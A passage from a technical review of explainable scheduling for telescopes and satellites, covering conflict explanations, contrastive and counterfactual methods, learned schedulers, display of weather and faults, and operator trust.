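MAPGEN's recommendations could fail because removing one conflict sometimes exposed another, and the software did not test recommendations before showing them. Bresina and Morris defend this partly by arguing that users learn about the problem by dealing with conflicts one at a time. That may suit a planner who has hours, but an operator whose satellite will be out of view in ten minutes needs a repair that works. The researchers ran the method in a separate copy of MAPGEN and did not study its effect on users, who were few and busy with the mission.

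### Arguments for and against an action

*Argumentation for Explainable Scheduling (Full Paper with Proofs)* (2018) represents a schedule as a set of arguments, each standing for the assignment of one job to one machine. Arguments attack each other when their assignments cannot both hold. A schedule is feasible if its arguments do not attack one another and together attack every argument left out. An operator who forbids an assignment makes its argument attack itself, and one who requires an assignment removes all attacks on its argument. An explanation can then identify the attack that rules out an assignment.

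*Explaining AI Decisions in Autonomous Satellite Scheduling via Computational Argumentation* (Powell and Riccardi, 2024) uses numerical weights instead. Its example is a satellite that photographs ten targets, processes the images and sends them to the ground. Software that learned by trial and error sets the schedule. At each moment, every possible action gains points for conditions that support it, such as available power or a visible target, and loses points for conditions and rival actions that count against it. The totals are meant to show why the scheduler chose one action over the others.

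At one point the satellite sent down its image of target 4, an action that scored 4.01, rather than its image of target 7, which would have scored 2.12. Powell and Riccardi conclude that the choice was justified, but the two actions had identical scores for power, mission goal, a processed image and access to a ground station. The whole difference came from the probabilities that the scheduler had assigned to them. The explanation therefore only restates the scheduler's preference, and an operator who doubts that preference learns nothing from it.

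The weights can also hide the fact that an observation was impossible. A target the satellite cannot see should receive −5, enough to cancel the points in favour of photographing it. In the published example, target 10 was not visible but received −1, so the action scored 1.49 instead of −2.51. Even the corrected score is less informative than saying that the satellite could not see the target. Weighted arguments are better suited to comparing possible actions, provided that the weights do not simply repeat the scheduler's preferences.

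Powell and Riccardi's method needs more than 3,500 calculations for each of 9,000 time steps, and they did not test it with operators. A later University of Strathclyde thesis, *Explainable AI in satellite scheduling* (2026), combines argumentation with large language models and knowledge graphs, which store facts as linked items.

### Schedulers without a fixed order

Crosscheck's binary search depends on Copilot placing activities in a fixed order and not moving them afterwards. Many telescope schedulers compare whole plans instead. If such a scheduler is rerun on half the list, it may arrange that half quite differently, so there is no single step at which an observation failed. Intersecting intervals still works for constraints that do not depend on other observations, such as B's visibility and East's opening hours. It is less reliable when another observation occupies the slot, because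 the scheduler could have moved that observation.

*Why Not?* (Khan, 2026) describes a method for these schedulers. It adds a constraint that the missing observation must be in the plan, then uses the solver, the program that searches for a valid schedule, to check whether any schedule satisfies all the constraints. If none does, the method removes the constraints one at a time, putting one back only if its removal makes a schedule possible. The constraints left at the end form a minimal conflict. With n constraints, this takes at most n trials, far fewer than 2ⁿ, although each trial requires solving a scheduling problem.

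Khan tested the method on ten imaging requests for three radar satellites. Seven requests were impossible to schedule, and their conflicts contained two constraints on average and three at most. For comparison, Khan built a simpler explainer that examined the finished schedule without access to the solver. It attributed two of the seven failures to a missing radio link when the only decisive cause was a lack of storage. An operator who relied on that explanation might have paid for a ground-station contact that did not help.

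Three other requests could have gone to either of two types of satellite. One type had no radio link to the ground station, and the other had too little free storage. Khan's method reported both causes, while the simpler explainer reported only the radio link. Fixing either problem would have made room for the request, so the incomplete explanation would not have led to the kind of ineffective repair Khan warns about. But the operator would not have learned of the second repair, which matters because freeing 0.2 gigabytes of storage may be much easier than arranging a new ground contact. Satellite B is in the same position after West's fault, because either repairing West or keeping East open would be enough, and a message about only one site would leave out the other option.

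Several separate conflicts are harder to handle because each needs its own repair. Suppose B's objective also requires an observation before 21:20. B's visibility now conflicts with East's closing time and, separately, with the deadline. Keeping East open resolves only the first conflict. Crosscheck would report both, because each involves two constraints, but it would miss a third conflict involving three constraints until someone had repaired the pairs. Khan's procedure finds one conflict at a time, and the one it finds may depend on the order in which it removes constraints. The explanations stayed the same over eight runs, but those runs varied only the solver's random seed.

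A safer display would search for a complete repair and test it. Khan proposes assigning a penalty to each change operators can make, finding the set with the lowest total penalty that allows the observation, and solving the full schedule again to confirm that it works. The experiment tested a simpler version without this search, in which one correction derived from each conflict made all seven requests schedulable.

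Computing time limits what such a display can do live. Finding one conflict took 0.18 seconds with 25 requests and 11.3 seconds with 200. Explaining every impossible request in the 200-request case took 14 minutes. An interface could calculate an explanation only when the operator asks for it, or prepare explanations for high-priority observations in advance. Even so, these tests were far smaller than a network that follows 10,000 objects. Khan, who works for a company in the field, checked correctness on a single small case and did not involve operators.

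The method also identifies omissions that were not caused by a conflict. Two of the ten requests could have fitted into a valid schedule, but the solver left them out because they would have lowered the total score.

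## Explaining why one observation was chosen over another

When a scheduler drops an observation to improve the total score, and not because a constraint ruled it out, the explanation has to compare the schedule with another that was also possible. The operator needs the same comparison when an observation is assigned to an unexpected telescope or time. *Causal explanations for sequential decision making* reports wide agreement among researchers that people often ask for an explanation because a result differs from what they expected. In the two-telescope example, the operator might expect East to observe A because East has the clearer sky, but the scheduler has assigned A to West.

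### From an observation back to its objective

The simplest explanation is a trace from the observation back to the objective behind it, which one MACHINA interviewee wanted. Fitzgerald and colleagues note that objectives can come from other machines as well as from users, so the trace should also identify the user or machine that entered the objective. An operator who sees that another program requested the observation knows where to look if the priority seems wrong. The trace must also be able to show several objectives, because one observation of A might both update the catalogue and check for a manoeuvre. If it showed only the catalogue update, an operator could cancel that objective and not understand why the observation stayed in the plan.

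Some observations are scheduled to answer a specific question. In *Hypothesis-Driven Sensor Tasking for Space Domain Awareness*, Dagan, Becker and Sunberg consider a satellite that unexpectedly changes orbit. The operator suspects that it has deployed solar panels, misfired an engine or changed mass. At each step, the software either keeps the existing catalogue plan or redirects a telescope to the satellite to help find out which suspicion is right. It would be wrong to label a redirected observation "catalogue maintenance". A useful trace would show the question the observation is meant to answer and the catalogue observation it displaced.

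A trace explains why somebody wanted A observed. It does not explain why West got the job, which depends on the score.

### What decided the score

Setting the scores of the two plans side by side shows where they differ.

| Satellite | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | West: 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 | East: 5 × 0.8 = 4.0 | 0.5 |
| B | West: 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 | West: 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 | 0 |
| C | East: 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 | West: 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 | 0 |
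| Total | 8.1 | 7.6 | 0.5 |

The whole gap comes from A. A went to West because West gets a better image of it. A is also the most important satellite, but its priority only makes the gap larger. If A had priority 1, Plan 1 would still win, by 4.5 to 4.4.

A breakdown lists only the terms in the formula, and an operator may assume that the formula includes the weather. The display should therefore name the facts that operators care about and the score leaves out:

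> A is at West because the image there is better (0.9, against 0.8 at East). The weather forecast did not affect this choice.

Software can generate the first sentence from the table, but the second depends on designers knowing what operators are likely to take for granted. The weather indicator in Detachment 1's whiteboard drawing suggests that weather is one of those things.

### The score display at the Rubin Observatory

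The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile has working tools for inspecting a much larger formula. Its scheduler will run a ten-year survey of the sky, choosing a new target every 30 seconds. Jones, Yoachim and colleagues explain in *Scheduling the LSST* that it can choose from about 1,500 candidate pointings by adding up weighted "basis functions", each rating the candidates on one factor. The main factors are how long the telescope takes to turn, how faint an object the image could show compared with the best dark-sky conditions, and how far each area of sky is behind its planned number of visits.

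These factors have different units. On one set of maps in the paper, the values for turning time run from −120 to about −4 seconds, and those for image depth from about −2.2 to −0.8 magnitudes, a unit of brightness. Displaying these raw values would make turning time look dominant whatever its weight. To show what decided a choice, the display has to give each factor's contribution after weighting.

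Even a correct breakdown of an observation's score can fail to explain why the Rubin scheduler chose it, because the scheduler compares scores only within a tier. It groups its observing programmes, which it calls surveys, into tiers, about ten for the full Rubin survey, and chooses from the highest tier that has a feasible observation. Masks also exclude parts of the sky, such as everything within 30 degrees of the Moon. Rubin Observatory's *Scheduler Overview* describes separate functions for checking whether an observation is feasible and for calculating its reward.

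The question "Why wasn't that field chosen?" can therefore have three answers: a rule excluded the field, there was something to observe in a higher tier, or the field scored lower than competing fields. If the tier decided the choice, showing the scores would be confusing, because the rejected field may have had the higher score.

The observatory's software for examining these choices, schedview, has two dashboards. According to Rubin Observatory, the one for use during the night shows maps and statistics for every basis function and reward at a chosen time. The other helps staff prepare for a night by showing simulation results, including a table of expected visits and plots of when each programme could observe. Rubin Observatory's *schedview Reports* explains that the notebooks behind some of these displays can be slow or fail, so an automatic job prepares some reports in advance.

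The rewards come from the scheduler's own code, which is much safer than inferring the reasons with a separate program. Rubin Observatory's *Source code for schedview.compute.scheduler* contains a function that sets a time, obtains the conditions and gets the scheduler's table of rewards. By default, the function takes the conditions from a model of the observatory. If the real conditions were different, the table could explain a choice that was never made. To explain a past decision, staff need the scheduler's state and the conditions from that time. Rubin Observatory's *schedview-snapshot* describes another dashboard for examining scheduler snapshots, such as those stored during observing.

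An exact breakdown of the scheduler's score can still miss why an observation was chosen, as an episode from the telescope's commissioning shows. Early on, observing specialists wanted the scheduler to follow a written test plan. According to Jones and colleagues, the specialists pointed the telescope at the field they wanted, and the scheduler then picked that field because it needed the least turning. A score display would have correctly given short turning time as the reason for the scheduler's choice, but it would have missed the specialists' plan. On the observatory's smaller Auxiliary Telescope, staff sometimes reordered observations or repeated failed ones outside the scheduler's interface, and these changes were hard to capture in the records. A trace that leaves out manual interventions will show people's decisions as the software's.

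### Forcing the alternative and solving again

An operator who asks why an observation was chosen usually has a particular alternative in mind. A contrastive explanation answers "why this and not that?" by showing what the alternative would have involved. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), Krarup, Krivic and colleagues showed 15 people plans from three scenarios and collected 168 questions. Of these, 157 were "why" questions, and the researchers classed 151 as asking about a specific decision in contrast to an alternative.

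People often did not state the alternative they had in mind. In the largest group, 75 questions, they asked why an action was in the plan. The classification treats the alternative as leaving the action out, but the person asking may have meant something else. "Why is West observing A?" could mean "rather than East", "rather than C" or "at 21:00 rather than later", and each has a different answer. An interface can avoid the ambiguity by letting the operator choose the alternative from a list.

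Krarup and colleagues turn the user's question into a constraint, add it to the planning problem and run the same planner again. The software checks the new plan against the original rules and displays both plans side by side, using colours to mark which actions are unchanged, new, removed or moved. The user can then stop or add another constraint and repeat the process.

In the example, the operator asks why A is at West rather than East, and the software adds the constraint that East must observe A. If a second look at the same satellite adds nothing to the score, the best plan that meets this constraint is Plan 2. The comparison shows that C moves to West, B stays put, no satellite is lost and the score falls by 0.5. It still omits the forecast, because the same formula scores both plans.

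Many telescope schedulers use heuristics, which can miss the best plan. The forced plan may therefore score higher than the original, in which case the operator has improved the schedule. If it scores lower, part of the gap may come from a poor second search and not from her idea. The display should show when the software cut the search short.

The planner can also satisfy a request without doing what the user wanted. Krarup and colleagues point out that a forced action may contribute nothing to the goal, or that the plan may immediately undo it. For example, East would meet the constraint "East observes A" even if it looked at A too briefly to get a measurement. Requiring an observation that counts towards A's objective would prevent this.

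Solving the problem again also takes time. Krarup and colleagues allowed three minutes for most of their test problems and six for one, and they warn that people may not wait if an answer takes much longer to produce than the original plan did. In a second study, users quickly arrived at the plans they wanted, but this does not show that those plans were better.

### What would have changed the choice

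A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the facts that would have led the scheduler to choose differently. If the quality of East's image of A rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the two plans tie at 8.1, and above 0.9 Plan 2 scores higher. The plans also tie, at 7.6, if the quality of West's image of A falls to 0.8 or that of East's image of C falls to 0.65.

Some counterfactuals are arithmetically correct but useless. Plan 2 would also catch up if West's image of C improved to 1.15, but the scale stops at 1. AIhub's *Counterfactual explanations for reinforcement learning* (2022), an interview with the researcher Jasmina Gajcin, describes one difficulty as judging whether the altered situation can be reached from the real one. For a telescope operator, the most useful counterfactual is one she can check or bring about. For example, East might reach 0.9 with a longer exposure, if there is time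 for one.

### Schedulers that learn from experience

The explanations so far depend on a formula that people can read. In reinforcement learning, software tries out many decisions, usually in simulation, and adjusts itself towards those that earn more reward. The result is often a neural network that takes in the current situation and outputs the next action. Its choice comes from thousands of numerical settings, none of which stands for "image quality" or "priority".

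*Deep RL for Fast Long-Horizon Operations Scheduling on NASA's Carruthers Geocorona Observatory*, by Zhang, Craig and Waldrop, describes one such scheduler already in use on a spacecraft that studies the Earth's outermost atmosphere. The spacecraft launched in September 2025 and has used the learned scheduler by default from the start. Besides looking at the Earth, it must observe enough stars to measure how sensitive its cameras are.

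The team earned trust mostly by making the schedule easy to check. The scheduler places "activity blocks", which are sequences of images that people have already checked. Using blocks cuts a 60-day plan from about 4,300 decisions to 900. A mask removes every block that would break a power or temperature rule or overlap a period when imaging is forbidden. About 90 per cent of the options are unavailable at any moment. Two teams then independently check the finished schedule. Mission scientists said in internal reviews that the blocks were much easier to follow than lists of single images.

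If the mask removed a star, the software can report the exact reason, because it applied a written rule. The software has no such record for a star that was allowed but not chosen. An engineer could swap that star into the finished schedule and recalculate the mission's cost function, which measures how inaccurate the estimate of the cameras' sensitivity would be. This would show whether the network's choice was good, but not why the network made it.

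The two can differ because the full cost function was too slow to calculate after every star. During training, the network instead received a partial version every two simulated days, tested against one randomly chosen case. The two can also differ by chance. The trained network generates 50 schedules with some randomness in its choices, and the software keeps the feasible one with the lowest cost, so a star may be in the plan only because it belonged to that schedule.

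Some methods estimate which inputs most influenced a network's choice. Baier, Keane and colleagues argue in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* that these methods do not show how an action serves the agent's long-term objective or how the agent expects to deal with the consequences. For example, a scheduler might pass over a bright satellite because a better chance comes in an hour, and a list of influential inputs would not reveal that reason.

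Another approach they mention splits the agent's prediction of future reward by source. Suppose a learned scheduler predicts that observing A will eventually earn 6 points for custody and 2 for the catalogue, while observing C will earn 3 and 4. It chooses A, by 8 points to 7, and the display can show that A's 3-point advantage in custody outweighed its 2-point disadvantage in the catalogue. The predictions may be wrong, but they are the actual basis for the choice if the scheduler makes it by adding them up.

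*Toward Automated Operational Assist in Satellite Fleet Management via Organizational MARL* (Soulé, 2026) presents a simulated fleet of eight satellites, with a panel that splits each step's reward into eight parts, including observing tasks, data delivery, energy and collision risk. The panel shows operators what the fleet has just gained or lost, which is different from the reward it was predicted to earn. A satellite that saves power for a later observation may earn little at the time, so the panel could make a sensible choice look poor.

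### A readable copy of a sensor-tasking agent

Fan and colleagues address the question most relevant to telescope operators, which is why an agent selected one space object over another. They trained a reinforcement learning agent to assign sensors in a distributed network, then built a Bayesian network, a set of variables linked by probabilities, from the trained agent. The Bayesian network serves as a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories. It stands in for the agent and is easier to query.

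Software can use such a classifier to find a counterfactual by changing facts about an object until the predicted choice switches. One counterfactual might be that the agent would have chosen C if another telescope had observed A within the past hour. Fan and colleagues tested the approach in simulation and report that the counterfactuals gave useful information about the agent's decisions.

The answers describe the copy, so their value depends on how closely the copy matches the agent. A copy that agreed with the agent on 95 per cent of choices would still disagree on 35 of 700 observations. Operators may ask about those 35 in particular, because they are more likely to question a surprising choice than a routine one. If the agent picks the obvious object nine times out of ten, a copy that always picks the obvious object will reach 90 per cent agreement without explaining any of the exceptions.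 Developers should therefore measure agreement on choices that were not used to build the copy, and report agreement on unusual choices separately.

The interface can also check each explanation before showing it. If the copy would have chosen a different object from the agent, the interface should withhold the explanation. If they agree, it can give the altered facts to the agent and see whether the agent's choice switches too. This second check matters because a copy can make the same choices for different reasons. For example, it might rely on the time since an object was last seen, while the agent relies on the uncertainty of the object's orbit.

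Those two quantities usually rise together, which causes problems for methods that vary one input at a time. *Explainable AI for Radar Resource Management* (2025) addresses this in a learned agent that divides a radar's time among its targets. LIME, a common method, changes the inputs slightly, records how the output changes and fits a simple model to the results. It assumes that the inputs are independent, but a target's position and the cost of tracking it are linked. Varying them separately can create impossible situations, and the agent's response to those is poor evidence about its real decisions. The paper's modified version of LIME uses a second neural network to keep the inputs consistent with each other.

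Counterfactuals can also cover a whole sequence of decisions. *Exploring counterfactuals in continuous action reinforcement learning* (AIhub, 2025) describes a method that looks for a sequence of actions that would have performed better while staying close to what happened. The method can leave some decisions unchanged where fixed rules must apply. A telescope team reviewing a bad night could use something similar to find a few changes that would have helped. These changes would be advice for future nights and wouldn't explain why the agent made its original choices.

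*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) tested the idea on people who were not experts in machine learning. The researchers generated altered images from video games such as Space Invaders and concluded that these were useful for helping people identify a flawed agent. Spotting a flawed agent is also a good test for explanations of schedules, but a game screen is much easier to take in than a night of observations at several sites.

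### Explanations worded by a language model

Fitzgerald and colleagues mention a large language model as a possible future way of interacting with MACHINA. For a contrastive explanation, such a model could turn "Why isn't East watching A?" into a constraint for the scheduler, then describe the difference between the two plans in a sentence. The scheduler would still do the calculation. If the interface displayed the constraint before the scheduler ran, for example "East must observe A at 21:00", the operator could catch a misunderstanding.

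A language model that receives only the finished schedule is in a different position. Asked why A is at West, it might write:

> A is at West because it is tonight's highest-priority target and West offers the most reliable conditions.

Both reasons in this made-up answer are wrong, although they sound reasonable. Lowering A's priority would not have moved it to East, and West has a 0.6 chance of clear sky, compared with 0.9 for East. The model gave reasons that often apply to telescope schedules instead of the actual ones. An operator worried about cloud would be falsely reassured, because the scheduler did not take cloud into account.

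Human experts can make the same mistake when they have only the schedule. While developing the Carruthers scheduler, Zhang and colleagues found that if the reward consisted only of penalties, the software kept scheduling 30-second idle periods. It had learned to put off the next penalty, which the team could see because they knew how the reward worked. Somebody who saw only the schedule might have guessed that the spacecraft was saving power.

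A safer design gives the language model a record of the calculation, including the objective, the score differences, the rules that excluded other options and the result of solving again. Instructing the model to use only those facts does not guarantee that it will, so separate software should check every name, number and stated cause in its text against the record. Knowledge graphs like those in the University of Strathclyde thesis could supply such facts. For routine questions, a fixed sentence with blanks for the numbers may work as well and is easier to verify.

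### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

An explanation is faithful if it gives the reasons that produced the choice. One way to test this is to change the supposed reason, rerun the scheduler and see whether the choice changes. This test gives different results for the three reasons that have come up for putting A at West.

| Supposed reason | Change | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
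| West has the better image of A | West's image quality for A falls from 0.9 to 0.7 | 7.1 | 7.6 | The choice switches |
| A has the highest priority | A's priority falls from 5 to 1 | 4.5 | 4.4 | No switch |
| West has better weather | West's chance of clear sky falls from 0.6 to 0.1 | 8.1 | 7.6 | No effect |

The test works for both written formulas and learned schedulers, because it only requires running the scheduler again. If a learned scheduler makes some choices at random, developers would have to repeat each run many times and compare how often the choice switches.

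Changing one factor at a time can miss a real reason when two apply at once. If a field is too close to the Moon and also below the telescope's altitude limit, lifting either restriction alone leaves the field excluded. Testers therefore need to change some factors together, while avoiding combinations that could not occur.

One way to test a language model's explanations is to tell it that the scheduler chose Plan 2 and ask for the reasons. If its explanation is as fluent as the one it gave for Plan 1, and doesn't mention that the record contradicts the claim, then fluency is no evidence that either explanation is true.

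Developers can also test explanations by asking people to predict what the scheduler will do next. An operator who has learned that A was assigned to West because of image quality should expect the schedule to stay the same if the forecast there gets worse. An operator who has instead read about West's "reliable conditions" would expect A to move to East, and could wait for a change that the scheduler cannot make.

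## Showing weather, maintenance and other outside conditions

In the two-telescope example, the scheduler plans around the maintenance at East but ignores the cloud over West. If the screen shows only a spanner icon beside East and a cloud icon beside West, an operator could reasonably assume that the plan allows for both. The display has to show each condition and whether the scheduler took it into account. It should also show how old the information is, because a maintenance calendar may stay accurate for weeks while a cloud report can be useless after 20 minutes.

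### Closures known in advance

Daylight and planned maintenance are the easiest conditions to handle because they have a start and an end. Software calculates daylight from the telescope's position, so that information does not go out of date. Daylight can still greatly reduce coverage. Joint Commercial Operations' *JCO Mission Gaps* (2025), a list of needs from the Space Force cell that directs commercial sensors, reports gaps of 8 to 12 hours a day in the cell's coverage of important geosynchronous satellites, mainly because its telescopes cannot observe them in daytime.

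Maintenance dates come from the staff who do the work, and they change when a job overruns. *Converting the ANU 2.3 telescope to fully automated operation* (2024) describes a scheduler that divides each day into eight sessions and reserves some for technical staff. Astronomers' observations can only go into the night session, so they cannot overlap with the reserved sessions.

An older Air Force system, described by Herz, Stoner and colleagues in *SSA Sensor Tasking Approach for Improved Orbit Determination Accuracies*, handled closures more crudely. It gave each site a list of objects to track over 24 hours and left the timing to the site. For a known outage, it could only reduce the number of tracks it requested. Suppose a site normally makes 240 tracks a day and closes for two hours. The system would request 220, but its list could still include a satellite visible only during the closure,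 which the site could not track.

A display should draw each closure on the telescope's timeline, with its start, its end and the date staff last confirmed it. An operator can then see whether an observation falls within a closure.

### Cloud

Cloud covers the sky for about 20 to 30 per cent of scheduled time at ground-based observatories, according to *Multi-modal transmission forecasting for the Vera C. Rubin Observatory* (Ma and Bloom, 2026). About 10 per cent of the time, Rubin's site has thin or patchy cloud that a telescope can work around.

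Cloud also affects satellites that photograph the Earth. Hadj-Salah, Verdier and colleagues (2019), in *Schedule Earth Observation satellites with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report that operators may discard up to half of the images because of it. Two later papers cite different figures, both taken from earlier research. *Agile Earth observation satellite scheduling over 20 years* (2020) gives about 35 per cent for the Landsat-7 satellite, and *Simulated annealing based heuristic for multiple agile satellites scheduling* (2020) gives about 60 per cent for observations in general. Because these figures vary so widely, the record of an operator's own sensors is a better guide.

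Schedulers that plan weeks ahead cannot use nightly forecasts, so some allow for average weather losses. *Automated Scheduling of Doppler Exoplanet Observations at Keck Observatory* (2024) describes a scheduler that leaves a random 30 per cent of its quarter-nights empty. It blocks whole quarters because bad weather usually ruins all of a quarter or none of it. This gives a realistic estimate of how much work the telescope will finish, but the gaps are unrelated to the weather on those dates. A display should label them "weather reserve" so that people don't read them as forecasts.

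Many schedulers do not allow for weather. Rahab Lacroix, Lemaire and colleagues (2026), in *Scheduling Ground-Based Telescope Observations with Uncertain Nights*, believe that the usual practice is to plan each night as if it were the last, taking the best remaining observations first. In their example of four stars worth 6 points in total, this method earns 4 points if only one night is clear and 5 if two are. Another plan earns 3 points in the first case and all 6 in the second. The better plan therefore depends on how many clear nights to expect.

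The difference may be rare in practice. In the first computer tests, allowing for uncertain weather improved the expected result in only 84 of 3,922 solved cases. Many of those cases had so few observations that all of them fitted anyway, so the tests provide little evidence about an oversubscribed telescope. The model also treats each night as either completely clear or completely lost.

Other schedulers use current conditions or forecasts. The ANU telescope ranks its waiting observations again under current conditions each time it is ready for a new one. An afternoon preview of its night can therefore only be provisional, and the screen should label it as provisional. *End-to-end science operations in the era of extremely large telescopes* (2022) describes plans for the Giant Magellan Telescope to combine current and predicted conditions with the availability of its instruments. In satellite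 tracking, *Combined SSA Sensor Tasking for Space-to-Space and Ground-to-Space* (Herz, Herz and colleagues) describes a 2017 system that uses US government cloud forecasts to help work out which observations are possible from the ground.

### How quickly a cloud report ages

The Rubin Observatory has unusually good cloud data. An all-sky camera produces a new map about every 32 seconds, and a weather satellite supplies an image every ten minutes. High cloud can cross the most important part of the sky in 10 to 25 minutes, so a map from half an hour ago may show cloud that has gone.

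Moving cloud is manageable for a single exposure because the scheduler commits the telescope only about 90 seconds ahead. An existing method tracks cloud between camera images and steers the telescope towards clear patches. Ma and Bloom cite a result in which this method collected 66 per cent more light on representative nights of patchy cloud. But more than 80 per cent of the survey's time goes to pairs of observations, typically 33 minutes apart, and cloud during the second mostly wastes the first. Cloud that will arrive in half an hour may still be below the camera's horizon.

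Ma and Bloom trained a neural network on both the camera and the satellite data to forecast further ahead. At 20 minutes ahead, it made 22 per cent fewer "false clear" errors (forecasting clear sky that turned out cloudy) than their version of the existing tracker. They left out periods of bright moonlight and almost total cloud, so the gain may not hold in those conditions. They estimate that the survey would benefit by between 0.1 and 1 per cent, and call that estimate optimistic.

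Each source of cloud data has limits. Scattered moonlight can look like cloud in the camera's images. The satellite measures infrared, which does not directly show how much starlight reaches the ground. Clouds also vary in how much light they block. Ma and Bloom call a patch of sky cloudy if it lets through 63 per cent of the light or less, but a bright satellite might show through cloud that hides a faint one. A useful display would give the expected loss of light in the direction of the target, the source of the estimate and its age. Converting that loss into a probability of success takes a separate calculation.

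### Faults, and facts that only the operator knows

Fault reports come from the telescope itself and can overturn a plan within seconds. *The capabilities and performance of the Automated Planet Finder Telescope* (2015) describes two programs that monitor the weather and the equipment and can override the scheduler if they detect a threat to the telescope. When this happens, the display should show that a safety monitor stopped the observation. Otherwise, an operator may look for the reason in the scheduler's priorities and not find it.

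The absence of a fault message is harder to interpret, because the telescope may be healthy or may have lost its connection. Displaying "No status since 19:40" is less misleading than leaving on a green light from the last message.

The operator may also know things that no sensor reports, such as a change in the commander's intent. One operator interviewed by Fitzgerald and colleagues wanted final approval of every schedule so that people could adjust it for such information. Final approval lets the operator stop a bad plan, but a rejection alone does not give the scheduler the reason. If a colleague at East phones to say that smoke is drifting towards the dome, and the operator rejects the plan without entering that information, the next version may point the telescope into the smoke again.

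She needs a way to record this as a temporary closure. The entry should include her name and an expiry time, since nobody else will know when the smoke has cleared.

### Counted, uncounted and unknown

For each outside condition, such as weather or maintenance, the scheduler may have taken it into account, the system may have information about it that the scheduler didn't use, or the system may have no information about it.

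| Condition in the example | Status | Label on the display |
|---|---|---|
| East closes at 21:30 | Counted: the plan has nothing at East after that time | "Used in this plan" |
| 40% chance of cloud at West | Uncounted: the scores are the same whatever the forecast | "Not used in this plan" |
| State of West's camera, after its status messages stop | Unknown | "No status since 19:40" |

The middle row is the dangerous one, and a weather indicator like the one Detachment 1 drew would not cover it. A sentence beside the observation could give both the forecast and its status:

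> West has a 40% chance of cloud at 21:00 (forecast issued at 18:00). This plan does not take cloud into account.

The label "used in this plan" should also include how the scheduler used each condition. Keck's scheduler counts weather as a long-run average, and the old Air Force system counted maintenance as lost capacity, but neither checked whether a particular observation was possible. A plan may also rely on an outdated forecast. If the scheduler used the 18:00 forecast and a new one arrived at 20:30, the display should show both times and mark the observations whose outlook has worsened.

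Designers must also find out where the software applies a condition. The 2017 satellite-tracking system uses cloud forecasts while it works out the possible observations, before it scores any of them. If a forecast removes an observation at that stage, cloud will not appear in a breakdown of the scores, even though it was the whole reason for the removal, so the label has to come from the step that removed the observation.

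### The gap in commercial sensor data

In mid-2025, the Space Force lacked much of this information about commercial sensors. Joint Commercial Operations sends companies a list of satellites, which they observe in order of priority. In its June 2025 document, the organization said it had no interface for monitoring which sensors were available. It asked for a map showing the sensors' fields of view and status, and for forecasts of cloud, rain and wind at each site to help predict whether an observation would succeed.

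Tracking outages was a particular weakness. Staff checked dashboards by hand and relied on companies to tell them when data stopped, which the document describes as prone to error. Companies did not yet have to report planned or sudden outages. Joint Commercial Operations said it might require these reports once it had software that could use them.

MACHINA, part of the proposed remedy, would send requests to the companies' sensors and receive replies forecasting when each sensor could see its target. Those forecasts would meet only part of the need, since a telescope can have a satellite in view while its dome is shut. The work on urgent requests was still in development and testing, and the main obstacle was assembling enough sensors within the budget. Some of these gaps may have closed since.

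The document also suggests monitoring the flow of data and showing an alert when a normally busy sensor stops transmitting. This needs no cooperation from the company, but a cloudy night can trigger the same alert as a fault. Another suggestion is to check status messages against the data, which should arrive when a sensor reports that it is working and stop when it reports that it is not. Any display that relies on companies' reports would benefit from this check.

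### Finding the cause of a missed observation

The same data help explain missed observations. Joint Commercial Operations wants an alert whenever a satellite goes unobserved for too long and neither weather nor visibility accounts for it, because the satellite may have made a large manoeuvre. This inference works by elimination, so it depends on accurate information about weather and equipment. A telescope failure will look like a manoeuvre if the system has no record of it, and a real manoeuvre may go unnoticed if the system attributes misses to cloud by default.

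The image can narrow down the cause.

| Evidence | Likely cause | Bearing on trust in the scheduler |
|---|---|---|
| An image with few or no stars, and cloud on the sky camera | Cloud | Depends on whether the forecast warned of it and another site was free |
| No image, and a fault message | Equipment | Little, unless the scheduler already had notice of the fault |
| Stars but no satellite | Wrong predicted position, or a target too faint to detect | The orbit data or the exposure may be at fault |
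| The satellite was below the horizon at the planned time | Scheduler error | Direct evidence of a missing or broken rule |

The age of the orbit estimate helps with the third row. Harris and colleagues treat an estimate as expired once its predicted direction is off by half a degree, at which point a typical telescope would probably miss the object. They expect a well-established estimate to last at least 24 hours. If a telescope finds stars but no satellite an hour after a good update, a manoeuvre is more likely than ordinary drift.

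Harris and colleagues also test how often software attaches an observation to the wrong object or files it as unknown. Either mistake would leave a red mark on the operator's timeline even though the telescope had observed the satellite.

Even a correct cause can mislead. Suppose cloud hides A from West at 21:00. "Missed because of cloud" is true, and it makes the loss sound like bad luck. But the forecast had warned of cloud, and Plan 2 would have given A to East. A fuller message would say:

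> West missed A because of cloud. The 18:00 forecast gave a 40% chance of cloud, but the plan did not use it. East had a clear sky at 21:00.

This message gives the operator a reason to trust the scheduler less on cloudy nights but not on clear ones.

### How knowing the cause affects trust

Dzindolet and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, tested what happens when people learn why an automated aid makes mistakes. Participants used the aid to help them decide whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier. They trusted it at first, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation raised trust and reliance, even when that trust was unwarranted.

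The first half of that result supports naming causes, since an operator who sees unexplained red marks may give up on a sound scheduler. The second half suggests a risk, since an operator who sees a plausible excuse for every miss may trust a poor scheduler for a long time. The experiments do not show how strong this effect would be for telescopes. Participants learned why the aid might go wrong in general, whereas a telescope display would give a cause for each miss. Detecting a camouflaged soldier is also a simpler problem than planning a night's schedule.

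Later experiments on target detection found that people trust an aid less when it fails on tasks they find easy. A telescope operator might likewise trust a scheduler less after it misses a seemingly easy target, such as a bright satellite on a clear night, even if the satellite had manoeuvred without warning. She might also forgive a long run of misses under cloud that a better scheduler would have avoided.

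Totals by cause would help to correct both reactions if they separate avoidable misses from the rest. For example, if West misses 50 observations in a month, 30 of them because of cloud, the total "30 lost to cloud" suggests that the weather is to blame. But if the forecast had predicted cloud in 24 of those cases and another telescope had a clear view, the fault lies largely with a formula that leaves out forecasts. Moving an observation may take another satellite's slot, however, so the software should rerun each night's schedule with the original forecast included before it labels a miss avoidable.

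## Showing how likely the schedule is to succeed

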